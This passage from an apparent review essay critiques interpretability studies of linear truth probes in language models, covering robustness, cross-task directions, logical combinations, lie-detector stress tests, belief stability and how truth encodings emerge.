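They also report that the largest Llama model was the least robust, but their slopes are a poor basis for comparing models. They call the slopes standardised, yet a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and one of theirs is −5.30. If the same damage to the text raises perplexity less in a large model than in a small one, the large model's slope will be steeper even when the AUC falls by the same amount in both.

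As a control to distinguish reading from memory, researchers could state the fact in the prompt and then probe the damaged sentence. The model would no longer have to recall the fact, so if separation fell just as far, the damage must have affected reading.

The translation result is the hardest to reconcile with the proposition description, because the perplexity figures suggest the models could process French and Spanish well. It also seems to conflict with what Bürger and colleagues found for German. The machine translations may have contained errors, and the use of a fixed layer is a particular concern, because a model might represent two languages in a common way only in its later layers. Until someone repeats the test with checked translations in every layer, the result is fairly good evidence that the mark of truth depends on language at some layer, but not that the model has no common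 mark at any layer.

More natural rewordings reduce probe performance less. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a doctor's shorthand notes and casual internet English. They trained probes on the textbook style in four models. On new questions in the other styles, the AUC was about 0.10 lower on average, and doctors' notes caused the largest drop. Testing on medical specialties left out of training lowered the AUC by only about 0.03.

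The probes did worse on questions from other exams, losing 0.12 on one set and 0.21 on another. Rewriting the questions to match the original format showed that format didn't explain the loss. So the probes partly depended on features of the exam they were trained on.

The small loss from a change of style may be weaker evidence about stored facts than it seems. Each prompt asked the model whether the answer was medically correct and told it to reply yes or no, and the researchers took the activations at the end of that question. Their probes did no better than the model's probability of saying "Yes". The probes may therefore have detected the answer the model was about to give, which a model could reach in a different way for each style.

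### One truth direction or many?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most of the probes transferred badly to the other tasks. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was below 0.5 for most pairs, and pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better.

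"Orthogonal" is a strong word here. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space of the paper's main model typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Many of the probes could therefore partly overlap, though not enough for one to substitute well for another.

The exceptions were three sets of general knowledge questions, which test stored facts. Truth directions transferred between these sets, and one pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The isolated tasks were biology and mathematics. A sum such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 requires a calculation, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic appear in much later layers than those for facts about cities. A model could mark recalled facts in one consistent way and calculated results in another.

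Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity allows representations of belief to be in different layers for different sentences. A single method of measuring belief could still be highly uniform, as long as it found them all.

Azizian and colleagues used probes to predict whether the model's own answers were correct, while Bao, Bürger and Poulis used sentences written by researchers. A probe on the model's own answers can succeed by detecting that a question is difficult, as Ashuach and colleagues showed for probes on questions alone. Signs of difficulty could easily differ between biology and arithmetic even if the model marked true sentences the same way in both.

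Logical combinations are a better test of whether a model marks propositions as true, because it can't store a separate entry for every pair of sentences. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Every probe did better than chance on both kinds of pair, though on three topics the probes did noticeably better with "and".

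A probe could pass both tests while ignoring the joining word if its score reflected only how many of the two statements were true. Pairs joined by "and" are true only when both statements are true, so every true pair would score higher than every false one. Pairs joined by "or" are false only when neither statement is true, so the ranking would again be perfect. A stricter test would mix the two kinds. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Japan" is false, while the same sentence with "or" is true, although both contain one true statement. A probe that ranked the second above the first would show that the model had taken the joining word into account.

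In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on each layer's running total of activations and on single attention heads. Accuracy was strong in large models, but coherence was only moderate. For uniformity, training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence for the use criterion. The results were most encouraging for single heads.

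Mendozza and Søgaard take this as evidence that models can have attitudes to propositions, at least on undemanding theories of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require more than a change in behaviour as evidence of use. They suggest checking whether a model performs better when its beliefs change from false to true. An intervention that only made "yes" more likely would change behaviour without passing this test.

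The evidence for uniformity also depends on which subjects researchers leave out of the probe's training data. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did about as well as the sum of seven probes, each trained on one task. A probe trained on varied data may therefore combine several directions and work on every subject in its training set, even if the model doesn't mark truth the same way across subjects. When Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training, performance on it dropped substantially.

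### Who is speaking, and what else is on the page

If a model marked the proposition itself as true, the mark would also stay the same whoever was speaking. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They then tested eight existing probes on 8,916 human-checked responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt.

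A wrong answer given in character is weak evidence against a stored fact, because the realist can say that the model still represents the truth internally. If so, these probes don't reliably detect that representation. They may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth in ordinary text, such as what the apparent speaker accepts. Bürger, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued that the truth directions are universal.

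Surrounding text can affect whether a model marks a statement as true, even when no character is involved. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied sixteen models in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using statements that are neither true nor false. Some mention invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others come from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

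The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others. They then moved the statements about invented places, drugs or words to the "true" side, retrained the probe, and counted the true statements it no longer classed as true, which came to 32.7% in the worst case. Doing the same with the familiar fiction caused far fewer losses. When the researchers put 100 of the invented statements in the prompt and asked the model directly, it withdrew up to 36.3% of its earlier judgements.

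Dies and colleagues describe both results as retracted beliefs, but the model's behavior changed only in the second. In the first, the model's activations for "Surat is located in India" stayed the same, and only the boundary that the researchers drew through the activations moved. This result shows that activations for true statements lie close to those for plausible statements about things that don't exist, so the pattern may partly reflect whether a sentence sounds like a fact.

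A later measure tests how well a belief survives alongside others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a believed statement P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which P(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

The statements x are all the others that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest score of any statement the probe counts as believed. The probe estimates P(P | x) from the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P". If a model didn't reject 200 other statements and still believed P given 176 of them, the stability would be 0.88.

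Across 12 models, that was the typical stability for facts about where cities are, compared with 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Strength of belief alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability. Stability also helped to predict how much a belief moved when a user repeatedly challenged it. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), less stable beliefs moved more than others of similar strength.

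One motivation for the measure is that a model might believe that Oslo is in Norway without ruling out that it is in Sweden. But most statements about other cities have no bearing on Oslo, so they should barely affect a well-organised set of beliefs. Some of the instability must come from the method, because doubt about x counts against P in the scoring. The rest suggests that how a model marks a statement's truth depends a little on the text before it, even when that text is irrelevant.

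### From a mark of truth to a stored fact

A truth probe reads the activations a model produces after processing a sentence, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the weights store. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how those activations might be related to what the weights store. In their data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. After a false statement such as "Paris is in Japan", the next statement about a city is more likely to be false too, so separating true from false helps a network predict what follows.

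A one-layer network trained on such data memorised the individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false only much later. Results from experiments on ordinary language models fit this account. If the account is right, a model marks a sentence as true or false by checking it against facts it has already stored, and it can do this however it stores them. A program with a separate entry for each wording could look up the relevant entry and give the same mark for every wording.

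As with Gekhman's probe, the complete sentence gives the model both halves of the fact. At the end of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", a model could mark the sentence as true just by recalling who Cruise's mother is. It could therefore mark the fact as true whichever name comes first, even if it could recall the fact in only one direction.
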